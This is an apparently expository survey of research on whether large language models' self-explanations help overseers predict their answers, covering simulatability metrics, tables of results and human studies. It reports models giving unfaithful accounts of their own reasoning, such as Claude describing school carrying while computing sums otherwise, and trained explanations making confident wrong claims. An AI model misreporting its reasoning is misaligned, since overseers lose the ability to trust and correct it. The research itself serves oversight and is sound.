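# When an AI model's explanations of itself mislead the people who oversee it

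## What overseers infer from a model's explanation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain in ordinary language why they gave an answer. Researchers call this a self-explanation. Doctors who check a suggested diagnosis may read one, and so may auditors who look for bias in a hiring tool. They use it to judge the case in front of them and to learn about the model, which mostly means learning to predict its answers. A reader who knows why a model answered one question expects to know roughly how it will answer similar questions.

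*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which that expectation fails. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. When then asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no.

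The facts in the explanation are sound and the reasoning is coherent. (Chen and colleagues do note that "yes", the official answer in the test set they used, may not match what a visitor to Casablanca would find.) But anyone who took the explanation at face value would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 consistently treats pork as scarce in Casablanca. Fact-checking would not have caught this, because every sentence one could check is about Morocco or sandwiches, not GPT-4.

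Self-explanations differ in when the model writes them. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning first and then produces an answer with that reasoning in view. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, when a user asks the model to justify what it has already said. The chain of thought looks like the safer guide, since the answer at least follows from text that the reader can see, and Chen and colleagues expected it to do better. It had no clear advantage in their tests, nor in those of Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

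Readers of either sort of explanation hope to get information that the model has about itself and that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Researchers call this privileged access, and they disagree about whether models' explanations provide it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any view of that process. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own explanations help others predict its behavior slightly better than explanations from different models that gave the same answer.

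### From an explanation to a prediction

Readers use a system's answers and explanations to build a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a refrigerator. Its owner can work the controls without understanding the thermodynamics, so a mental model can be useful even if it leaves out the internal mechanism. But it does have to help people answer what-if questions, such as what happens if they turn a dial.

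For a language model, the what-ifs are nearby inputs, which resemble the input being explained but differ in some respect, as the pork belly question differs from the BLT question. The literature calls them counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues take theirs from tables of real cases, such as descriptions of heart patients that differ in at most two recorded features.

In the Casablanca case, the reader sees the question, GPT-4's answer and its explanation. From the explanation, the reader infers a rule that GPT-4 never stated explicitly, something like "food made from pork is hard to find in Casablanca". Given a new question about pork belly, the reader uses general knowledge (pork belly is pork), applies the rule and predicts that GPT-4 will answer "yes".

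Inferring a rule from a model's explanation takes judgement. One explanation in the study by Chen and colleagues was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human on average. The follow-up question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation showed that the model answers all such questions by comparing lifespans. Others thought they could predict nothing, because the explanation gives no lifespan for a turtle or a shark. Both readings seem reasonable. To reduce such disagreement, Chen and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together logically entail an answer to the new question, and not to guess if they don't.

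The other weak point is the premise that the reader adds. Chen and colleagues tell their readers to stick to the model's claims even when those claims are wrong, and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. So if a model has explained that an elephant weighs about one pound and therefore could not easily defeat a macaque, the reader should predict that it will also say an elephant would lose a fight with a tiger. If it has explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should predict "yes" for pigs, because pigs are omnivores. But a model that does not class pigs as omnivores will answer "no". That answer is consistent with its explanation, but the reader's prediction will still be wrong. Chen and colleagues accept such errors because probing the model's knowledge for every question would take too long.

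Mayne and colleagues are less willing to judge an explanation by questions that depend on information it doesn't contain. In their example, an explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up question compares a pea and a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires its estimate of the dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give. This is a fair objection to a method of scoring explanations, and a good reason to test them on inputs close to the original. It is less reassuring to an overseer, whose prediction is still wrong even if the cause was the model's odd beliefs about, say, pigs.

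The notation of Chen and colleagues makes the inference exact. A model $M$ takes an input $x$ and produces an output $o_x$ and an explanation $e_x$. The reader's mental model is a function $h_{e_x}$ that assigns to a new input $x'$ the output the reader expects. When the reader cannot infer anything, the function returns a special symbol:

$$h_{e_x}(x') = \bot$$

For example, an explanation about pork has no bearing on whether it is easy to find a café in Casablanca.

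To score an explanation, one collects a set $C$ of nearby inputs and removes those for which no prediction follows. Call the remainder $C^*$. Simulation precision is the share of $C^*$ on which the reader's prediction matches the model's actual answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 if the reader's prediction matches the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose $C$ holds questions about pork belly, pepperoni pizza and cafés. The café question isn't counted. The reader predicts that pork belly and pepperoni pizza are both hard to find. GPT-4 gave a different answer about pork belly, so precision can be at most one half.

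All this assumes short answers that a reader can guess outright, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the reader predict a set of possible outputs, and counts the prediction as correct if the model's output falls inside the set. For example, a reader who is told that a summary should include the key event, and is shown an article on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, can narrow the possible summaries to those that mention the ceremony.

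### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Precision measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a person or another model predict the explained model's answers on nearby inputs. Older work on explainable AI names two other properties a reader may want from an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the output.

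The BLT explanation is plausible but predicts the model's answers badly. The chopsticks explanation sounds absurd, yet it predicts the model's answers about pigs fairly well, provided the model repeats its mistake. Chen and colleagues give the model's raw weights, the enormous tables of numbers that determine its output, as an example of an explanation that is faithful but not simulatable. The weights are by definition a perfect account of how the model reaches its answers, but a human reader can't use them to predict those answers.

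An explanation can also lead to good predictions without being faithful. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside the model Claude as it added 36 and 59, and found one internal path that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Someone who believed this account would still predict Claude's sums correctly whenever both methods give the right total.

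Researchers disagree somewhat about how closely an explanation's faithfulness is tied to whether it helps people predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues use prediction as the test, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related answers. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring faithfulness from a user's success. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output, choosing random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, and so would get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, even though the highlighted text had played no part in the system's reasoning.

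Their case concerns judging whether an output is correct, but the warning also applies to predicting new outputs. Good predictions show that an explanation is useful on the inputs people have tried. That is enough for many purposes, but relying on the explanation becomes risky with untested inputs, where only a correct account of the mechanism would justify an overseer's confidence.

### Uninformative and misleading explanations

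An explanation can fail by supporting no prediction, as with the café, or a wrong one, as with the pork belly. Simulation precision reflects only the second failure, because it excludes every input on which the reader makes no guess. It also lacks a baseline, so it does not show whether the explanation improved the reader's predictions. A reader who has seen only the model's answer may already be able to predict fairly well how the model will respond to other inputs.

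For that, researchers ask for the prediction twice. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor $P$ first sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the nearby input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and then sees the same material together with the explanation $e$:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

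An explanation was informative if accuracy rises from the first prediction to the second, and misleading if accuracy falls, which is how Hong and Roth interpret a negative change. No change on average is harder to interpret, since the explanations may have been uninformative, or may have helped on some inputs and misled on others. Mayne and colleagues add a stricter category for single cases, calling an explanation highly misleading when every predictor in a panel predicts wrongly after seeing it.

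*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found both failures in explanations of models' mistakes and unusual behavior. Before special training, the models' explanations did not help predictors. After training, the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer, many of them wrong. These explanations still helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than with no explanation.

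A wrong prediction is worse for an overseer than no prediction. A reader who can't predict what GPT-4 will say about cafés knows that and can ask the model. But a reader who has concluded that GPT-4 considers pork scarce in Casablanca has no particular reason to ask about pork belly, the one check that would expose the error, because the answer seems settled.

Overseers also apply a wrong rule to other inputs. People are fairly cautious about generalizing from a bare answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a model had answered one question, and for most randomly chosen pairs of questions this did not change their estimate of whether it would get the other one right. An explanation can supply the general rule that a bare answer lacks. Chen and colleagues measure how widely an explanation applies by its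 simulation generality, the diversity of the nearby inputs on which it supports a prediction. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". Generality makes an accurate explanation more useful, but in an inaccurate one it leads to more wrong predictions, which will tend to err in the same direction.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise hold that in high-stakes settings a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than having none. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement. An empty explanation can also do damage if readers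 stop checking because it is fluent, though a reader with no explanation at least has no false rule to apply.

Overseers need predictions of this kind for three tasks. To decide when to rely on an answer that no one has confirmed, they judge whether the model is likely to be right in a case like this one. To audit a system, they infer how it treats cases they have not seen. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a hiring model's explanation is that it rejected a 28-year-old woman for her limited Python and Java, and an auditor who reads this will expect the model to reject a man with the same skills. To anticipate errors, overseers use one mistake to work out where the next will come. A reader who finds "3+3=7" in a model's explanation of a sum, for example, starts to look for the same mistake elsewhere.

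## How often self-explanations lead to wrong predictions

To count wrong predictions, researchers repeatedly test what a reader would infer from a model's explanation, under controlled conditions. For example, Mayne and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether an employee was likely to leave her company soon. She was a married woman aged 31 to 40 in an entry-level sales job, with low pay and no more than two years at the company. GPT-5.2 answered yes and explained that her short tenure was the strongest risk factor.

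The researchers then picked a similar input, an employee who matched the first except that she had a postgraduate degree and had stayed three to five years. They asked five language models to predict GPT-5.2's answer about her, first without the explanation and then with it. They then gave the new case to GPT-5.2 and compared its answer with the predictions. With the explanation, all five models predicted "no", because the longer tenure removed the main risk, and GPT-5.2 did answer "no".

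### Early results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Chen and colleagues published the first measurements of this for explanations in free-form language. Their main test set, StrategyQA, consists of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, like the one about the BLT. Language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and three annotators judged what the explanation implied about each question.

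Simulation precision, the share of predictions drawn from a model's explanations that match its actual answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. Random guessing would score 50%. Predictions based on GPT-4's explanations were therefore wrong 16 to 19% of the time. These errors all came from cases where the explanation seemed to settle the question, because the annotators had already excluded the roughly 40% of questions where it did not.

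Precision was higher, at 85 to 93%, on a task in which the model picks the better of two replies to an online post. GPT-4 replaced the annotators for this task. The models got 67% of the answers right, compared with 76% on StrategyQA. So a model's explanations don't necessarily lead to better predictions on tasks where the model is more often right.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the measure could tell good explanations from bad ones by making a model justify the opposite answer to questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The forced explanations led readers to wrong predictions more often than right ones, because the model's answers to related questions mostly didn't follow the argument it had been told to make.

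In ordinary use, nobody labels the bad explanations, and readers can't identify them by how convincing they sound. Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and explanation type, and compared the ratings with each explanation's precision. The correlation was 0.012 by one standard measure and 0.021 by another, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Noisy ratings can't explain such a low correlation, since different raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. The comparison covers only genuine attempts at explanation by two capable models, so readers might still be able to spot plainly absurd explanations.

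These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. A reader who knew the right answer to every StrategyQA question, and expected the models to know it too, would have correctly predicted about 76% of their answers to the original questions without seeing any explanation. That is close to the average precision of 80%, though the follow-up questions may have been easier or harder than the originals.

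### Predicting with and without the explanation

Mayne and colleagues made the missing comparison in a much larger test of 18 models from five families: Qwen 3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 (Google), GPT-5 (OpenAI) and Claude 4.5 (Anthropic). The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the largest were among the strongest systems available in January 2026, when the researchers tested the commercial models.

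The models answered questions with two possible answers from seven datasets. Six are tables of patients, employees, bank customers and census respondents, and the seventh is a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an explained input and a nearby one, 7,000 in all. Taking the nearby inputs from existing rows of the tables avoids impossible combinations of features. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

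Five language models served as predictors. Their accuracy without explanations varied from one explained model to another, and an improvement of ten points means more when there were only twenty points to gain. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible and call the result the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

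Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made the predictions perfect, 0 means they made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means predictors did worse with them.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11 to 37%. The table shows seven of the models, with the share of highly misleading explanations in the last column.

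| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
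| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Depending on the model, predictors who saw an explanation were still wrong on 18 to 30% of inputs that differed only slightly from the one explained.

Larger models did not reliably explain themselves better. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest overall, and the commercial models showed no clear trend. Longer reasoning before answering produced a small improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2.

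NSG measures how much an explanation contributes to a reader's predictions, not how accurate those predictions end up being. Gemma 3 4B has a higher NSG than Gemini 3 Flash (36.5% against 30.8%), but predictors who had read the explanations were slightly more accurate about Gemini 3 Flash, because their predictions about it were already more accurate without them. Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs the accuracy figure, while NSG is more useful for judging whether the explanation was worth reading.

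NSG also varied widely by subject. Across all the models, it was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the car dilemmas. All four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models scored below zero on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on them but 34% over all seven datasets, so an overseer who knew only the overall figure would not have known that the model's explanations made predictions worse on moral questions.

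Some of the remaining errors come from randomness in the model's answers rather than from faults in the explanations. A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and no explanation lets a reader predict which answer a given run will produce. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for two models by asking them each nearby question many times and calculating the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, well above the 35.6% and 34.9% achieved with the explanations. The ideal predictor would be right about 94% and 97% of the time, compared with 81% for real predictors with explanations. Randomness accounts for about a third of the remaining errors for the Qwen model and about a seventh for the Gemma model.

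The method can also count an honest explanation as a failure. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily, and only because the instructions required a choice. If that was true, nobody could have predicted its next answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that one would have to ask the model repeatedly to check whether its choice was arbitrary, which their main test does not do.

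### Errors repaired and predictions spoiled

A positive NSG is compatible with a good deal of harm. Suppose that a predictor considers 100 nearby inputs and gets 70 right without the explanation. With the explanation, it corrects 15 of its 30 errors but also abandons 5 predictions that were right. It now has 80 right, so

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.80 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{10}{30} \approx 33\%$$

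An NSG of 33% is about what the best models in the study achieved, yet in 5 cases here the explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The formula uses only the difference between repaired and spoiled predictions, so the same score could come from anywhere from 10 repairs and no spoiled predictions to 30 repairs and 20 spoiled predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* counts both the predictions that explanations repaired and those they spoiled, for three smaller models answering questions about Wikipedia passages. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a nearby input, which was a different question about the same passage. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, post-hoc explanations repaired 90 of 1,204 predictions and spoiled 51, while chains of thought repaired 332 and spoiled 43. Chains of thought therefore had a much larger net gain, 24 percentage points compared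 with 3, but spoiled almost as many predictions. Across all three models, both types of explanation spoiled about 4 to 5% of predictions.

In one case, seeing the model's chain of thought turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The passage was about the Mongol court of the fourteenth century. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that Kusala had died after a banquet with Tugh Temür, supposedly poisoned by El Temür. The follow-up question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Without the chain of thought, the predictor predicted that the model would name El Temür. With it, the predictor switched to predicting that the model would call the question unanswerable, a sensible inference because the reasoning described a different man's murder. The model answered "El Temür".

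The "highly misleading" figures of Mayne and colleagues, about 6 to 15%, only approximate how often explanations cause wrong predictions. The definition doesn't account for what the five predictors expected without the explanation, so the figures include pairs on which some or all of them would have been wrong anyway. In those cases the explanation failed to help but did not cause the error. The figures also exclude any explanation that turned four predictors from right to wrong if the fifth stayed right. The share of explanations that did harm could therefore be lower or higher than the published figures.

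The predictors tended to be wrong on the same pairs. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the average predictor was wrong on about 18% of pairs. If the five had made their errors independently at that rate, all five would have been wrong together on about 0.02% of pairs, but they were all wrong on 7.7%. Some of these explanations must have led every predictor to the same wrong prediction, as when GPT-5.2 justified staying on course by a principle of inaction and then swerved once the victims' sexes were swapped. In other cases the model may have given a second answer that nobody would have expected. Either way, asking several similar readers gives an overseer little protection, because they will often agree on the wrong prediction.

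### Predictors that bypass the explanation

Most of these results rely on language models as predictors, because paying people to make thousands of predictions is slow and expensive. This method is reliable only if the models use the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that they can score well without using them.

They explained text classifiers, which are simpler programs that sort texts into fixed categories such as professions or emotions. Some explanations listed the words or concepts that had influenced the classifier, and others gave reasons in sentences. The predictor saw a description of the task and some texts with the classifier's labels, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, so a predictor that simply labeled every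 text correctly would match it exactly half the time.

In one condition, the predictors received the task description and the category names but no information about the classifier. They still matched its output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. To reach 70%, a predictor has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably, language models often misclassify the same texts as the classifier does. Explanations raised the match rate only a little for three of the four predictors and lowered it for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

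The content of the explanation sometimes seemed to matter very little. One task was to use short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method described the concept behind "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", and marked the concept as counting against the label. Predictors had the same average score, 0.712, with either method. Telling them explicitly to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

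Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" stops the predictor from relying on general knowledge alone, but an explanation can reveal the names. Poché and colleagues wrote a sham explanation that gave only the name of the hidden category, so that a text in Class_0 came with the concept "surgeon". It outscored every real method of explanation. Once the predictor knows what the labels stand for, it can go back to solving the task itself without learning anything about how the classifier works.

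How much of this carries over to self-explanations is uncertain. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of what they read. Comparing scores with and without explanations also gives some protection, because a predictor that ignores the explanation scores about the same both times. This lowers the measured gain and can't create one. On the datasets with known right answers that Mayne and colleagues used, the explained models averaged only 39 to 68% correct, so knowing the right answers would have been a poor way to predict the models' answers. A predictor could still have used its own answer as its prediction, which may work fairly well between language models with similar training.

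Explanations can also improve predictions without teaching the predictors much about the model. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, when the explained model kept its answer from one case to the next, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12 to 20% with them. Seeing two descriptions side by side, with one or two details altered, may have led them to assume that the details mattered. Part of the measured gain comes from correcting this tendency, and an explanation could do that just by giving good reasons for the first answer. Consistent with this, explanations from other models produced most of the same gain when substituted for the model's own.

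An explanation can also give the predictor facts it lacked. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the predictor saw the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the Wikipedia passage that the explained model could see, so any explanation that quoted the passage made the follow-up question easier. Even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage, presented as the model's main evidence, raised accuracy by about 4.5 points for Llama-3-8B, more than the model's own post-hoc explanation did. The large gain from chains of thought may partly reflect this effect, because they cited the passage step by step and much of their benefit remained when the predictor used them to predict a different model.

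### A benchmark that found no benefit

The earlier study *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Mayne and colleagues did. It tested four ways of explaining two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over all topics, none of the four reliably led to better predictions than no explanation.

The test consists of yes/no questions on twelve topics related to safety, including hiring decisions, flattery of users and the pursuit of power. The questions have no objectively right answer, so a predictor can't succeed by solving them. Each question is a short scenario with five gaps, each filled with one of fifteen phrases. From several hundred scenarios per topic, the researchers kept the fifteen whose answers were hardest to predict from other versions of the same scenario. The test questions also contain phrases that appear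 in none of the examples.

GPT-4 was the predictor. For each test question it saw the ten most similar examples with the explained model's answers, and in the explanation condition it saw an explanation for each of the ten. It never saw an explanation for the test question itself. It then estimated the probability that the model would say yes. If the model's actual probability is $y$ and the estimate is $\tilde{y}$, the penalty for that question is

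$$y \log \frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y) \log \frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

which is zero when the estimate is exact and grows as the two move apart.

Adding the models' own step-by-step explanations left the average penalty unchanged at 0.10 for the smaller model and raised it slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10, for the larger. Much of that increase came from one topic, questions about a model's awareness of its own situation, where the larger model's explanations raised the penalty from 0.12 to 0.27.

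Mills and colleagues checked whether the predictor, GPT-4, could use a good explanation at all. They used an artificial model that followed a simple formula, so they could write accurate explanations by hand. GPT-4's penalty was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which phrases mattered most, and 0.16 with the formula's actual weights. GPT-4 could apply a good explanation to new cases, at least for a model this simple, which makes it more likely that the real explanations contained little useful information.

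### How the choice of inputs and predictors changes the result

The two studies disagree less than it seems, because nearly every difference in design makes a benefit harder to find in *ALMANACS*. One difference is how much the test cases differ from the one explained. In *ALMANACS*, all five phrases in a scenario can change, and some of them are new, whereas Mayne and colleagues allow two changed features. An explanation is most informative about the cases most like the one it explains. When Mayne and colleagues let up to three and then up to five features differ for Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell each time.

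The predictors also started with different amounts of information. In *ALMANACS*, the predictor has ten answered examples before it reads any explanation, and those already reveal a lot about how a model behaves. Mayne and colleagues gave their predictors one example. An explanation can help more when the predictor knows less at the start.

The strength of the predictor has a similar effect. In the newer study, explanations improved the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 percentage points and that of the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by about 5. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, since they were already 78 to 79% accurate without explanations, compared with 65 to 68% for the weaker ones. But they also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, just under a quarter compared with about a third. Hong and Roth found the same pattern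 on StrategyQA, where explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The headline NSG figures are averages over all five predictors, so they probably overstate what explanations add for a capable reader.

The explained models and the questions differ too. The two models in *ALMANACS* are small and date from 2023, and in the newer study the smallest model also had the least useful explanations. Models of any size seem to have trouble explaining their answers to questions that have no right answer. Mayne and colleagues found the lowest scores on the car dilemmas, and on a set of questions about social stereotypes, the NSG was 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% overall for each. Neither group ran the other's test on its own models, so nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains.

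Even within one dataset, the way researchers alter a question can change which explanations look useful. Hong and Roth compared several kinds of alteration, including replacing a key word ("car" becomes "sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?") and changing a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds"). Explanations helped the weaker predictor most often when a word was replaced, while changed quantities were among the cases where they helped the stronger predictor most. Explanations did little for the stronger predictor on questions with added background facts, but it already got 63% of those right without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one.

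The same caution applies to comparisons between types of explanation. Chains of thought were far better than post-hoc explanations on the Wikipedia questions, where they supplied missing text. But Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanation addressed to the user led to better predictions than the raw reasoning. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant points in the longer text.

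Chen and colleagues scored an explanation only on questions that it seemed to settle, whereas Mayne and colleagues kept every sampled pair, even if the explanation didn't mention the features that had changed. If an explanation doesn't mention a patient's blood pressure and blood pressure turns out to matter, the omission can lower the score in Mayne's study, but Chen's annotators would remove the question. Chen's figure is therefore closer to the error rate of a reader who predicts only when the explanation seems to settle the answer, while Mayne's applies to a reader who has to predict every time.

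An overseer therefore has to choose test inputs that resemble the decisions they oversee. Chen and colleagues leave that choice to the people who build and use a model, and Mayne and colleagues suggest that a hospital might want a separate test on cases from its own setting. The figures for diabetes (43%) and the car dilemmas (6%) differ so much that an average from other tasks could be far wrong.

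## How people form wrong expectations from explanations

Language models made most of the predictions counted so far. Hong and Roth also gave the task to 28 volunteers, who tried to predict GPT-4's answers before and after reading its explanations. The volunteers were university students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth.

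### Confidence rose far more than accuracy

In the first phase, participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, guessed that answer, and wrote a short reason for the guess. In the second phase, they did the same but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. In one item, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

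There were 50 starter questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of the seven freely, and the other four altered the starter question in a fixed way. The modified Oscars question, for example, changed a premise.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% | +1 |
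| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaced key word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall, as published | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

Participants' mean confidence rose from 3.21, just above "moderately confident" on the scale they used, to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident". Accuracy rose by two percentage points.

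A gain that small could easily be chance. Each row of the table rests on 100 judgments, so there are 700 in each phase. The rows for the second phase actually average 63.6%, slightly more than the published total, which means 445 correct predictions compared with 430 before. If the two sets of 700 judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.636 \times 0.364}{700}} \approx 0.026$$

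or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

Participants judged the same items twice, so the two sets are not independent, which can make the estimate more precise. Significance then depends on how many judgments switched between right and wrong. A net gain of 15 would pass the usual test only if no more than 57 judgments switched (36 to right and 21 to wrong). Hong and Roth don't report that number. Even this test overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats 700 judgments by 28 people about 50 starter questions as independent. Differences between the changes in single rows mean very little, because the margin of error for a row of 100 is 10 points or more.

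The rise in confidence is much too large to be noise, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. The phase without explanations always came first. By the second phase, participants had already thought about each follow-up, chosen an answer and defended it in writing, which might have made them more confident even without explanations. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

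The instructions may also have made participants more confident. They encouraged participants to quote the explanation when giving their reasons. In one place, they described it as the reasoning of the "robot" (GPT-4) for the follow-up question, although GPT-4 had written it about the starter question. Participants who believed this had good reason to feel more confident.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of order by showing explanations to only half of their 64 participants. Participants predicted whether an image classifier would recognize a cat or a horse in a photograph. The explanations were heat maps on similar photographs, marking the areas that had influenced the classifier. People who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, but they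 were no more confident. Explanations therefore don't always raise confidence, though this doesn't settle what happened with GPT-4, because fluent prose may well be more reassuring than a heat map.

A second look could also have improved accuracy, so the two-point gain may overstate what the explanations contributed. Either way, participants finished the study much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people accepted a model's answers more readily after an explanation, even when the answers were wrong.

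### Why the model judges gained more

Hong and Roth's model judges seem to have gained far more than the participants did, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. Much of the gap arises because participants had to guess every time, while the judges could decline to answer and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as an error.

In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, and GPT-4 wrote both the chains of thought and the follow-up questions. The judge answered 57% of the questions without an explanation and 91% with one. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%, but its overall score rose from 48% to 81%, mainly because it answered more questions. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

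That is still much more benefit than people got. The judges were also poor stand-ins for individual participants. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same yes/no prediction as the participant 60% of the time before the explanation and 59% after it. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 57% in both phases. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. An overseer therefore can't rely on model judges' gains to tell whether explanations help human reviewers.

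### Earlier tests of simpler explanations

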